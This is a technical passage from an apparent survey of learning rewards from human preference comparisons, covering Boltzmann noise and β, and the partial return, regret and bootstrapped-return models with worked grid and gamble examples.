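Estimating β can improve reward inference when feedback is limited, even though the theorem shows that the Boltzmann rule tolerates any wrong β with unlimited data. Ghosal and colleagues tested robots that had five pieces of feedback. When the simulated person was very noisy, a robot with a fitted β inferred rewards much better than one that assumed β = 1.

Suppose a person with β = 1 compares two options five times, and the better one is worth 1 more. They pick the better one with probability 0.73 each time, so there is about a one in eight chance that most of their five answers are wrong. If three of the five are wrong, a robot that starts from even odds and assumes β = 1 gives the wrong ranking a probability of 0.73. A robot that assumes β = 5 gives it 0.993. With enough further answers, both robots would eventually favour the right ranking, but the one that assumes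 β = 5 may act on the wrong ranking before then.

Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability the model gives it under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. Assuming a low β therefore mostly makes the robot less confident, and they advise erring on the low side.

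How well the robot tolerates a wrong β also depends on whether it is free to rescale the reward. Suppose it knows that one option is worth 1 and has to learn the value of another, which is worth 3. A person with β = 1 prefers the second with probability 0.88. A robot that assumes β = 2 infers a gap of 1 rather than 2, so it values the second option at 2, however much data it collects. If the second option later succeeds only 40% of the time, its expected reward is 1.2, but the robot estimates 0.8 and chooses the first.

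Ghosal and colleagues also report that fitting β helped when people's biases were systematic, both in simulation and in a user study. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' poor results for the Boltzmann rule, because they fixed β at 10. A lower β makes the robot infer less from each biased choice, but it does not remove the bias. With β = 0.1, the robot watching the short-sighted person would still assign the truth a probability of 0.45 after one choice, but only 0.00003 after fifty.

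### People who are teaching or still learning

Someone who knows a robot is watching may act differently from someone who only wants to get a task done. A person who is trying to teach the robot that a puddle matters might make an exaggerated detour around it. A robot that expects such teaching can learn more from the detour. But if the person was just walking to the door, the robot may treat the lack of a detour as evidence that the puddle is harmless.

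Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer. They define four roles. A literal person simply acts well, and a literal robot interprets behaviour in the best way for such a person. A teaching person acts in the best way for a literal robot, and a teaching-aware robot interprets behaviour in the best way for a teacher. If U is the reward that the person and the robot achieve together, these definitions imply

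U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, teaching-aware robot)

The first inequality holds because the teacher adapts to the literal robot, and the second because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal person. The literal robot therefore has the better worst case. The teaching-aware robot does at least as well when the person is a teacher, so the choice depends on how sure the designer is that the person is teaching. The proof also assumes that a teacher correctly predicts how a literal robot will interpret each action, which someone new to the robot may not be able to do.

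People may also still be finding out what they like. A film service, for instance, may watch someone try several genres before they settle on thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove that what an observer can infer depends on how the person learns. If the observer knows only that the person's average shortfall per choice shrinks to zero, it can learn which option is best but not how much the others are worth. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule with increasingly accurate estimates of the rewards, the observer can recover the relative values of all the options. Such a person's continuing mistakes are informative because their frequency varies with the reward, as in the simulations by Chan and colleagues.

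### Learning the bias or trusting the feedback less

One way to avoid assuming a planner is to learn it. The simplest version uses tasks where the reward is already known, so that behaviour reveals the planner directly. To estimate β this way, Ghosal and colleagues gave people four known reward functions, asked for five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that made the answers most probable. This resolves the ambiguity between planner and reward, but only if people pursue an assigned reward in the same way as their own.

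Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn a much more flexible planner, using a neural network. They studied two ways to choose between combinations of planner and reward that fit the behaviour equally well. One used tasks with known rewards, and the other used a planner that starts close to rational and adapts to the person's behaviour. Chan and colleagues describe the benefit over the Boltzmann rule as very limited. Shah and colleagues attributed the weak results to the network, which planned less accurately than an exact algorithm. According to Skalse and Abate, they also concluded that the approach faces significant practical challenges. Stronger planners could make the idea work better, but a flexible planner also makes it easier to explain the behaviour with the wrong reward.

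The other reply is to keep the Boltzmann rule and treat a low estimate of β as a warning, as Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues did for the push towards the table. Suppose that, under the best candidate, one of two options always scores 1 more than the other. The estimate of β is then ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of choices that go to the better option. The estimate is 2 if the person picks the better option 88% of the time and 0.4 if they pick it 60% of the time. At 0.4 the robot could stop and ask for help, but it could not tell from the estimate alone whether the cause is carelessness, a missing feature or a wrong set of options.

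A low estimate of β is a sign of a wrong model, but it appears only when every candidate reward fits the person's choices badly. Here, the short-sighted person always takes the near reward, as a careful person would if the far one were worthless. The estimate of β therefore stays high while the robot becomes sure of the wrong reward. The error would show only if the robot also watched the same person start within four steps of both rewards. The person would then head for the larger one, and no candidate would explain both choices well.

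## Partial return: judging a segment by the reward it collects

Even a robot that is right about the options, the grounding and β can be wrong about the score. When people compare two segments, the feedback model has to specify which number they compare, called the *segment statistic*. The usual choice is the *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within a segment. For a segment σ of n steps,

partial return(σ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁

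The logistic rule then gives the probability that a person prefers σ₁ to σ₂:

P(σ₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(partial return(σ₁) − partial return(σ₂))))

As before, the size of the rewards takes the place of β.

### Why researchers use it

Christiano and colleagues brought this model into deep reinforcement learning. They compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. They did not discount later rewards, which assumes that people don't care when something happens within a clip, but they thought discounting would also be reasonable. Most researchers still don't discount, according to *SP3O* (2026), a paper on learning from comparisons of segments. *OPRIDE* (2026), which learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour, uses a discounted sum.

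The main advantage of partial return is convenience. A neural network assigns a number to each step, the program adds up the numbers for each clip, and training adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss. The calculation uses only what is in the two clips, so it doesn't require knowing what would happen after a clip ends or what the best behaviour would have been. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can use the resulting reward.

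Partial return is also justified in one special case. If two segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, the sum of their rewards is all there is to compare. Knox and colleagues show that judging by regret, the distance from optimal behaviour, gives the same preference probabilities in this case. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses summed rewards to simulate people's comparisons of whole trajectories, but not of short segments, because the resulting labels do not match human judgements there.

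Christiano and colleagues used short clips that generally began in different states, so the clips did not fit the special case. The researchers admit that the different starting states make the comparisons harder to interpret. In Atari games where points are rare, both clips often contained no reward, so a simulated judge that added up rewards rated them equal. Human judges comparing clips of a driving game tended to favour any progress towards passing another car.

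### A wall and a lottery ticket

Knox and colleagues use two clips of a fast car near a brick wall to show what partial return leaves out. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Suppose the scrape has a reward of −2 and everything else in both clips has a reward of 0. The partial returns are then 0 and −2, so the model predicts a 0.88 probability that a person will prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

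If the first clip ran for another second, it would include the crash, and the prediction would reverse. The model's prediction therefore depends on where the clip happens to end.

Their other example is a winning lottery ticket. Suppose a ticket costs 1 and has a one in a thousand chance of paying 100. Buying one loses 0.90 on average, but a clip of someone buying a ticket and winning has a partial return of 99. The partial return model predicts that people will almost always prefer that clip to one of someone keeping their money.

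This prediction is easier to defend than the one about the wall. Knox and colleagues think people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. If people judge the outcome, they are right to prefer winning to not playing. A robot that knows the odds can still work out that buying tickets is a bad idea, as long as it learns the prize's value relative to the ticket price.

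### Comparisons that hide the size of a reward

Knox and colleagues examine whether the robot can learn this much from comparisons. They suppose that people judge exactly by partial return and compare every pair of segments of a given length as often as needed. The feedback model is *identifiable* if every reward function that best fits these comparisons has the same optimal policies as the true reward function. Knox and colleagues prove that partial return can fail to be identifiable in three ways. In each case the robot's model of the person is correct, so the failure comes from partial return itself and not from a mismatch with real people.

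The first problem arises when people never make mistakes. Suppose a robot can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that yields 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is better because it is worth 0.5 on average. If winning were worth 9 instead, the gamble would average −0.5 and the safe action would be better. But someone comparing the three outcomes would rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases. From these comparisons, the robot may infer that winning is worth 9 when it is worth 11, and then avoid a gamble it should take.

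Mistakes provide the missing information, because under the logistic rule their frequency depends on the gap between the two rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more about a reward than perfect ones. In the example, people would wrongly prefer safety to winning in about 1 in 60,000 comparisons if the prize were 11, and in about 1 in 8,000 if it were 9.

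That is enough to distinguish the two prizes in theory, but it requires a huge number of comparisons and mistakes that follow the logistic rule exactly. If people also answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assume, they get about 5% of these comparisons wrong whichever prize is correct, and the difference is almost impossible to detect. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data.

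Simulations by Knox and colleagues suggest that noise does not reliably solve the problem. They used small grids with a safe ending that gave a reward of 50 and risky endings that gave one of two rewards with equal probability. The robot learned from 3,000 comparisons generated by the partial return model. When the risky rewards were 100 or −1,000, it did badly in all ten grids with noiseless comparisons and well in all ten with noisy ones. When the risky rewards were 1,000 or −50, it did badly in all ten either way. A simulated person would practically never prefer 50 to 1,000 by mistake, so noisy labels for that comparison contained almost no more information than noiseless ones.

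A better remedy is to ask people about the gamble itself. Someone choosing between the safe action and an even chance of winning or losing will take the gamble if the prize is 11 and refuse it if the prize is 9, so the choice distinguishes the two prizes even if the person never makes mistakes. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free preferences between probability distributions over whole trajectories determine the reward closely enough to rank all policies in the same environment. Their result is based on von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. Such preferences are harder to collect in practice because a single clip shows only one outcome, so an interface would also have to convey the odds.

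Error-free comparisons can also fail to reveal the size of a reward when every action has a certain outcome. Knox and colleagues prove this with a small task similar to the following example. A robot can cross a muddy yard in one step and lose 10 points, or go round it in two steps. If each step of the detour loses 3 points, the detour is better, because it loses 6 in total. If each loses 7, the detour loses 14 and the mud is better. In both cases, a person who compares single steps prefers a step on the detour to a step in the mud.

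Two-step segments would solve the problem here, since people could compare the whole detour with the mud. But the problem returns when a detour is longer than the segments, so no fixed segment length is safe for every task. Still, in 30 randomly generated grids, Knox and colleagues found that a robot learning from noiseless partial return comparisons did better as segment length increased from 1 step to 20. The effect was weaker with noisy comparisons.

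### A constant that can reverse the goal

Noisy comparisons of single steps would show that a step in the mud is 7 worse than a step on the path, but not the absolute reward of either step. Rewards of −10 and −3 fit that gap, and so do −15 and −8. If the rewards are −10 and −3, the two-step detour totals −6, which is better than −10 for the mud. If they are −15 and −8, the detour totals −16, and the mud is better at −15.

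This second failure affects segments of any length, as long as the two being compared are equally long. If we add a constant c to the reward for every step, both n-step segments gain n·c. The logistic rule depends only on the difference between their total rewards, so every comparison has the same probability as before, with or without noise. Discounting within the segments does not change this, because both still gain the same amount. Comparing gambles does not change it either if all their outcomes have the same number of steps.

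The constant can change what the robot should do. On the board of nine squares, adding 2 turns the reward of −1 per step into +1, so the best policy is to avoid the charger for as long as possible. Both rewards fit the comparisons equally well, so which one the robot learns depends on details of the learning algorithm unrelated to what people want.

Knox and colleagues encountered this problem with real people's comparisons. Their participants judged three-step segments of a van's route through a grid, where each step on a plain road gave a reward of −1 and reaching the destination gave 50. When the data contained no segments that ended early, the behaviour learned with the partial return model scored −12.7, on a scale where 0 matches random driving and 1 is optimal. The regret model scored 0.999 on the same data. Including segments that ended early was a small change to the data, but it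 was enough for the partial return model to learn near-optimal behaviour too, so the failure came from something the original comparisons left undetermined.

Many systems set the constant by convention, without evidence about which value is right. Christiano and colleagues shift the learned rewards to have an average of zero, noting that the comparisons do not determine the constant. On the board, where every step is worth −1, this would make every step worth 0, and the robot would have no reason to go to the charger. Other researchers limit the range of the network's output or penalise large weights, which also picks a constant without such evidence.

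### Fixing the length or adding steps at the end

The constant is harmless if every trajectory from a given state has the same length. Suppose an episode on the board always lasts ten steps, and a robot that reaches the charger early waits there. Adding c to every step, including those spent waiting, adds 10·c to every trajectory and leaves their order unchanged. The order is also unchanged in a task that never ends, if discounting keeps the totals finite.

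Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes from their experiments. In the simulated robotics tasks, where an episode would normally end when the robot fell over, they replaced the ending with a penalty that the robot had to learn. In the Atari games, they did not tell the learning algorithm when a life or an episode ended. They explain that endings reveal information about the task. For example, if falling ends the episode and every step has a positive reward, a robot has an incentive to stay upright whatever people have said about falling. Knox and colleagues suggest that the weakness of partial return may also help explain why fixed lengths are so common.

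A fixed length changes the task, however, because someone has to decide what happens after the robot reaches its goal, and that decision can affect which behaviour is best. If the robot waits at the charger, people need to see some clips of it waiting, or the learned reward for waiting will be a guess. Knox and colleagues advise researchers who fix the length to explain the bias this introduces.

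One workaround keeps the original task but adds steps with reward 0 after it ends, and includes segments that finish early. Suppose that in one segment the robot reaches the charger on the first step, followed by two added steps, while in another it spends all three steps walking. The partial returns are −1 and −3. If we add a constant c to the reward of each real step only, they become −1 + c and −3 + 3c, and the gap changes from 2 to 2 − 2c. With c = 2 the gap is −2, so the model predicts that people will prefer the segment where the robot keeps walking. People's actual comparisons would contradict this, so the robot could rule out that constant.

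Knox and colleagues call this fix imperfect because it assumes that people also value the time after the end at 0. Someone might instead think that a robot can do other useful work once it has finished charging. If they value that work at 1 per step, they see the early finish as worth 1 instead of −1, which is 4 more than the other segment. From this gap, the robot would infer a penalty of 2 per step, twice the true penalty.

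Skalse and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion about partial return, partly because they allow comparisons between segments of different lengths. They prove that noisy comparisons can then determine the reward of every possible step exactly. The proof compares a single step with an empty segment, whose return is 0. If β = 1 and people prefer the step 27% of the time, its reward must be

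ln(0.27 / 0.73) = −1

The proof is correct, but it is hard to see how a person would compare a clip of a robot with an empty clip. Skalse and colleagues also prove that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, which are easier to show to people, leave some uncertainty about how the reward is spread over the steps, but not enough to change the optimal policies in that environment. Both proofs set the reward after a task ends to 0, as Knox and colleagues do.

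### One step and no discount factor

The third failure concerns the discount factor γ. Suppose a robot can collect a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 three steps later. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 2 · 0.9³ = 1.46, so the robot should wait. With γ = 0.7, waiting is worth only 0.69, so it should take the reward of 1 now.

If people compare only single steps, the comparisons contain no information about γ. The partial return of a one-step segment is its immediate reward, because discounting multiplies it by γ⁰ = 1. People would prefer a step worth 2 to a step worth 1 for every γ. Noise, fixed-length tasks and gambles between single steps do not help identify γ. Comparisons of chatbot responses commonly treat each response as a single step.

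The designer can supply γ separately, and Skalse and colleagues assume it is known. If γ is unknown, the segments have to be longer. Suppose one segment earns 0 and then 2, while another earns 1 and then 0. The gap between their discounted returns is 2γ − 1, so people prefer the first with probability 0.69 if γ is 0.9 and 0.60 if it is 0.7. The robot could estimate γ from how often people prefer the first, but only if people apply the same discount within a short clip as over the whole task. Knox and colleagues are sceptical of relying on a discount factor here, because research in psychology and economics has found that people do not usually discount the future by a constant factor per step.

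## Regret: judging a segment by its distance from optimal behaviour

Partial return counts only what the robot collects during a segment. Knox and colleagues propose that people also take account of where the segment starts and where it leaves the robot. Their segment statistic is *regret*, the amount by which the decisions in a segment fall short of optimal ones. People who judge by regret tend to prefer the segment with less of it:

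P(σ₁ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))))

### Two steps towards the charger and two steps away

When every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a segment σ that starts in state s₀ and ends n steps later in state sₙ is

regret(σ) = V\*(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V\*(sₙ))

V\*(s₀) is the best return the robot can get from the start. The bracket contains the reward it collected plus the best return it can still get from where it ended up. Regret is therefore 0 if every step was optimal, and positive otherwise.

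On the board of nine squares, where each step earns −1, suppose that one segment goes from the centre to the charger in two steps and another goes from the centre back to the starting corner. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. But the state values are −2 at the centre, 0 at the charger and −4 in the corner, which gives

regret(towards) = −2 − (−2 + 0) = 0

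regret(away) = −2 − (−2 − 4) = 4

The second robot has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the first segment with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.98.

Regret also handles the case of the car heading for a brick wall. Suppose the car starts safe, with a state value of 0, and the clip ends when a crash worth −100 has become unavoidable. The partial return is 0, but the regret is 100. If the clip runs on to include the crash, the partial return drops to −100 and the value of the final state rises to 0, so the regret is still 100. The prediction no longer depends on whether the clip ends just before or just after the crash.

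The difference between regret and partial return matters most when rewards are rare. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) plotted reward and regret for 5,000 samples from a simulated robot picking objects out of a bin. The robot received most of its reward on completing the task, while regret was spread more evenly over the steps. Comparing two clips from the middle of the task can therefore be informative under the regret model even when both have a partial return of 0.

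### Taking luck out of the calculation

The formula above fails when chance affects the outcome. In the earlier choice between a safe action worth 0 and an even gamble on 11 or −10, gambling is optimal, so the starting state has a value of 0.5. A robot that gambles and loses gets a regret of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5, far more than the 0.5 it gets for playing safe. If it wins, its regret is −10.5, but a distance from the optimum can't be negative.

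Knox and colleagues correct this by removing the luck from each step. Luck is the difference between how a step turned out, rₜ + V\*(sₜ₊₁), and what the robot could expect from that action, Q\*(sₜ, aₜ). Here it is 10.5 for a win and −10.5 for a loss. Adding it to the first formula cancels the outcome and leaves the general form:

regret(σ) = Σ (V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)) = −Σ A\*(sₜ, aₜ)

Regret is thus the negative of the sum of optimal advantages. With discounting, each term in the sum also has a factor of γᵗ.

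| Segment | Partial return | Regret, first formula | Regret, general form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble and win | 11 | −10.5 | 0 |
| Gamble and lose | −10 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Play safe | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the prize were 9 instead of 11, gambling would have a regret of 0.5 and playing safe would have a regret of 0. People who judge by regret without error would therefore show whether the gamble is worth taking, which error-free comparisons of partial return cannot do.

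The first formula still suits someone who judges a segment by how things turned out. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat its negative as a separate segment statistic, the *change in expected return*. In one example, a van that enters a tunnel comes out of another tunnel at random. One exit has a sheep on it, and coming out there gives a reward of −50 and ends the task. The change in expected return ranks the van that ends up best off highest, while regret ranks vans by the quality of their decisions. When transitions are deterministic, the two statistics always rank segments the same way.

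### Why regret fixes the optimal policies

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model, unlike partial return, is always identifiable. They need only two facts about people's choices: the segment with lower regret wins more than half the time, and segments with equal regret split evenly. The logistic rule satisfies both, and so does a person who never makes a mistake. The proof has four steps:

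1. With unlimited comparisons of every pair of segments, the best-fitting reward function reproduces exactly how often people prefer each segment, because the true reward function does.
2. One segment beats another more than half the time exactly when it has lower regret. The learned reward function must therefore rank all segments by regret in the same order as the true one.
3. A segment has a regret of 0 if all its actions are optimal and a positive regret otherwise. The segments tied for first place in the ranking are therefore exactly the optimal ones, under both reward functions.
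4. An action is optimal in a state exactly when some optimal segment takes it there. The top of the ranking thus reveals every optimal action in every state. A policy is optimal if it uses only those actions, so the two reward functions have the same optimal policies.

The proof works because the lowest possible regret is always 0 and always indicates optimal behaviour. A segment with the highest partial return isn't necessarily optimal, since it may be the result of a lucky gamble.

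For the same reason, adding a constant to every reward cannot hide a change of goal. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot considers a reward of +1 per step on the board instead of −1. Wandering forever would then be worth 10, so a step into the charger, which earns 1 and ends the task, would have a regret of 9. The two-step segment from the centre to the charger would have a discounted regret of 8.1, and the segment leading away would have a regret of 0. People's comparisons would be inconsistent with these regrets, so the robot could rule out the +1 reward.

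Even single steps carry information about the discount factor, because their regret depends on future rewards. If the choice is between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 three steps later, taking the 1 has a regret of 0.46 when γ is 0.9, while waiting has a regret of 0.31 when γ is 0.7. The majority's preference between the two first steps shows which choice is better.

Comparisons by regret can also reveal that two actions are equally good, which demonstrations may hide. People who judge by regret would split evenly if asked to compare a step right with a step down from the centre of the board.

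### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that people compare every possible pair of segments as often as needed, including segments showing behaviour that no sensible robot would produce. It also assumes that the robot can calculate regret exactly for every candidate reward function and that people judge segments by regret, so it gives no guarantee if they use a different statistic.

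Even under these conditions, the comparisons don't determine the reward function itself. For example, another reward function for the board gives 0 for a step towards the charger, −1 for a step into the edge and −2 for a step away. These numbers are the optimal advantages under the original reward. Every segment has the same regret under both functions, so no comparison can distinguish them, with or without noise.

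That is harmless until the environment changes. Suppose someone opens a passage that takes the robot straight to the charger when it steps left from the starting corner. Under the original reward, the passage carries a penalty of 1 and the usual route a penalty of 4, so the robot should use the passage. Under the other reward, stepping left from the corner still carries a penalty of 1 but the usual route carries none, so the robot ignores the passage.

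### What the model expects of people

The regret model keeps the Boltzmann rule and adds assumptions about what people know. The first is that they can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues accept that this holds less well when people have less expertise, and compare it to the common assumption that people can give nearly optimal demonstrations. Their assumption is weaker, as the backflip example showed.

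People may still be unable to judge segments by regret. *SP3O* objects that a person may not know the optimal policy, and that judging by regret requires understanding how the whole environment works. A beginner at chess, for instance, may see a winning sacrifice as a blunder. The noise in the logistic rule allows for occasional mistakes, but most beginners would make this one every time, and a robot that assumed they judged by regret could conclude that they valued the piece for its own sake. *SP3O* instead assumes that people can predict how the robot they are watching will continue.

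Cho and colleagues instead object that the optimal advantage ignores the policy that produced the segment. Suppose a robot steps right from the centre of the board and then, following its policy, takes five more steps to reach the charger. The first step has an optimal advantage of 0, because an optimal robot could reach the charger from there in one step. Cho and colleagues would compare the value of the centre, −2, with this robot's actual return, −6, and count a shortfall of 4.

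They argue that ignoring the difference between policies can make a learner mistake poor decisions for bad luck. In their example, an optimal policy earns 20 after reaching one state, and a worse policy earns 10 after reaching another. Without labels showing which policy produced which data, the learner treats both results as chance outcomes of optimal behaviour and can prefer the wrong state. They therefore label every segment with its policy. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also includes the policy that generated the behaviour in its version of regret. This fits people who judge the particular robot they are watching, but it fits less well if they judge only the decisions they can see, since a short clip may not show that the robot will later take a detour.

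The general form of regret also assumes that people judge decisions rather than luck. If they judge outcomes, they will nearly always prefer a winning gamble to the safe action, and the safe action to a losing gamble. A robot that assumes regret gives winning and losing gambles the same score, because both began with the same action in the same state. If wins and losses are equally common in its data, gambling is preferred about half the time, so the robot infers that gambling and playing safe are equally good, and would do so even if the prize were 1,000. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' change in expected return would model these people's preferences better.

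Finally, people's picture of the environment has to be correct. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider this unrealistic in many applications, since one reason to build AI systems is to help with decisions that people cannot make well themselves.

### The cost of computing regret

Partial return can be computed from the rewards within a segment, but computing regret also requires the optimal values under the current reward function, which means working out the best behaviour for the whole task. Training changes the reward function thousands of times, and each change would require solving the task again. Early methods for learning from demonstrations had the same difficulty, and Knox and colleagues are optimistic that later improvements to those methods will also work for regret.

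Their experiments used an approximation based on *successor features*. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of steps taken and the number of muddy steps. The successor features of a policy are the expected totals of these features from a given state onwards. The program can then find the policy's value under any weights by multiplying each total by its weight and adding the results.

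Suppose one policy reaches a goal in two steps, one of them muddy, and another takes four dry steps. If each step has a reward of −1 and mud subtracts a further 1, the policies are worth −3 and −4. If mud subtracts a further 5, they are worth −7 and −4. In each case, the program uses the higher value as its estimate of the optimal value, without solving the task again. It estimates optimal action values in the same way. Training requires a smooth function, so Knox and colleagues replace the maximum with an average weighted strongly towards the best policy.

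They built the library of policies by drawing random weights, solving the task for each set and keeping each new policy. They stopped when 300 draws in a row produced no new policy, then removed every policy that was optimal under the true reward, since a real application would probably not have one. In one 10-by-10 grid, this process used 70 reward functions.

No policy can do better than an optimal one, so the estimated values are never too high, but they are too low when the library lacks a good policy for the current weights. An action can then appear better than anything in the library and have negative regret. Zero regret no longer guarantees optimal behaviour, and the identifiability proof doesn't apply. The method was also slower than learning from partial return, and its loss repeatedly fell and then spiked during training. Knox and colleagues kept the reward function with the lowest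 loss.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) calls such methods brittle and notes that researchers had tested them only in simple grid worlds. Another option is to train a neural network to output advantages directly, but it is hard to ensure that the best action in every state has an advantage of exactly 0. *PAWS* (2026) adds that comparisons constrain only the total for a segment, so a regret of 4 could come from two mistakes of 2 each or from one of 4. It therefore trains the policy using learned advantages over whole segments and avoids relying on the value for any single step.

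Hejna and colleagues avoid learning advantages at all. They define the optimal policy as one that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, with weight α. The optimal advantage then equals α times the logarithm of the probability that the optimal policy gives to the action:

A\*(s, a) = α · log π\*(a | s)

The program can therefore replace advantages with log-probabilities and train a policy directly on the comparisons, without computing a reward function or optimal values. Hejna and colleagues prove that their method recovers the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons generated by this version of the regret model. On simulated manipulation tasks, it performed as well as earlier methods based on reinforcement learning, ran 1.6 times as fast and used a quarter of the parameters.

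The bonus makes the method rank some good choices slightly below others, although none of them is a mistake. If a state has two equally good actions and no other reasonable ones, the optimal policy gives each a probability of about 0.5, so choosing either scores −0.69α. In a state with only one good action, choosing it scores about 0. The difference disappears as α approaches 0.

### A hundred random grids

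Knox and colleagues tested how much a robot can learn from each kind of comparison when people follow the assumed model perfectly. They generated 100 grids, 5 to 10 squares high and 3 to 15 wide, in which each move had a fixed outcome. Each grid had one successful ending, while the failure endings, the mildly good and bad squares, and the rewards varied at random. One simulated person compared three-step segments by partial return, another compared the same segments by regret, and the robot learned from each person using the matching model.

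The table gives the number of grids in which the robot's behaviour scored above 0.9, where 1 is optimal.

| Comparisons | Regret | Partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

Regret did better than partial return with every number of comparisons, with and without noise in the answers. The difference in average performance was statistically significant except with only three comparisons. The approximation was therefore good enough to preserve regret's advantage in these grids, although it should work best in small tasks like these, with a few known features. Without segments that ended early, partial return did worse and regret did about as well.

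Regret's advantage over partial return was clearest in the grids with risky endings, where partial return often failed. Regret led to near-optimal behaviour in all ten grids for each of the four combinations of risky rewards, with or without noise.

The gap between regret and partial return narrowed with longer segments. In 30 deterministic grid worlds, regret did better for most segment lengths up to 10 steps. With error-free comparisons of 20-step segments, the two models performed similarly, and partial return sometimes did slightly better. This is probably because more of the longer segments reach the end of the task, after which there are no rewards for partial return to leave out.

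## Bootstrapped return and the beliefs of the person judging

The regret model needs people to have a correct picture of the environment. Marklund and Van Roy propose a segment statistic that doesn't. In their model, people look beyond the end of a segment, but they go by their own estimate of what will follow, which may be wrong. The *bootstrapped return* of an n-step segment that ends in state sₙ is

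bootstrapped return(σ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V(sₙ)

V(sₙ) is the total reward the person expects after the segment. The logistic rule applies as before. If V is 0 everywhere, the bootstrapped return is the partial return. The model makes the same predictions as the regret model if V equals the optimal value V\*, every action has a deterministic outcome, and both segments start in the same state.

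Bootstrapped return is meant to separate what people want from what they expect. Someone who prefers chess positions where the opponent has lost their queen may care only about winning. The robot can attribute that preference to the person's value estimate, V, and learn that only winning is rewarded.

### A treasure at the end of a row

In Marklund and Van Roy's main example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly. The numbers used here are illustrative and don't come from their paper. Suppose the robot is in the second of nine squares in a row, the treasure is in the ninth, and each step has a reward of −1. The person compares a segment with one step left, to the first square, and a segment with two steps right, to the fourth. The partial returns are −1 and −2, so the partial return model predicts a 0.73 probability that the person prefers the step left, whatever the person believes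 about the row.

The bootstrapped return depends on whether the person judging thinks the left edge is a wall or thinks a robot leaving there reappears on the right.

| The person believes | One step left | Two steps right | Likely preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edge is a wall | −1 − 8 = −9 | −2 − 5 = −7 | Right (0.88) |
| The row wraps round | −1 − 1 = −2 | −2 − 4 = −6 | Left (0.98) |

Suppose the edge is a wall but the person thinks the row wraps round. If a robot knows about the wall and assumes that the person also knows about it and judges by regret, it can explain their choices only by a large reward at the left edge. It will keep pushing against the wall. A robot that assumes bootstrapped return can instead infer that the person assigns a high value V to the first square. It then discards V and plans with the learned reward in the real row, where the treasure is to the right.

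### Two axioms and a theorem

We want a robot to learn a person's preferences between whole futures, but people can only compare short segments. Marklund and Van Roy connect the two with a pair of axioms:

1. Some reward function represents the person's preferences between whole futures, including uncertain ones, so that they prefer whichever has the higher expected total reward.
2. The person judges a segment by imagining how it continues. They have in mind one policy and one set of rules for the environment, and they prefer a segment exactly when they prefer the whole future it leads to under that policy and those rules.

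The person may imagine a poor policy and false rules. According to the theorem, if both axioms hold, some reward function r and value function V together reproduce all the person's preferences between segments, and in any such pair, r ranks whole futures as the person does. A robot that fits the segment preferences perfectly has therefore learned the right goal.

The second axiom requires that, in the imagined continuation, the long-run share of time spent in each state not depend on where the robot starts. This condition is needed because these futures never end, so their total reward is usually infinite. The proof therefore subtracts the long-run average from each reward and defines V as the expected sum of the differences. If the average is the same from every starting state, this subtracts the same constant at every step, which doesn't change the order of futures that all go on forever.

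The person must effectively believe that nothing in a segment has permanent consequences. That rules out someone who expects a robot at its charger to stay there forever and a robot in a pit never to get out. This is a substantial restriction, since irreversible mistakes are among the things people most want robots to avoid.

People who judge by partial return also seem to break the second axiom, because they ignore the future. Marklund and Van Roy make the theorem apply to them by adding a fictitious state with a reward of 0. These people can then be thought of as sending the robot to that state after every segment.

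### Learning from people with false beliefs

The learning algorithm fits r and V together, as two tables or two outputs of a neural network, by minimising the cross-entropy loss on people's choices. Unlike the regret model, it doesn't have to solve the task again whenever the reward changes, because it fits V directly.

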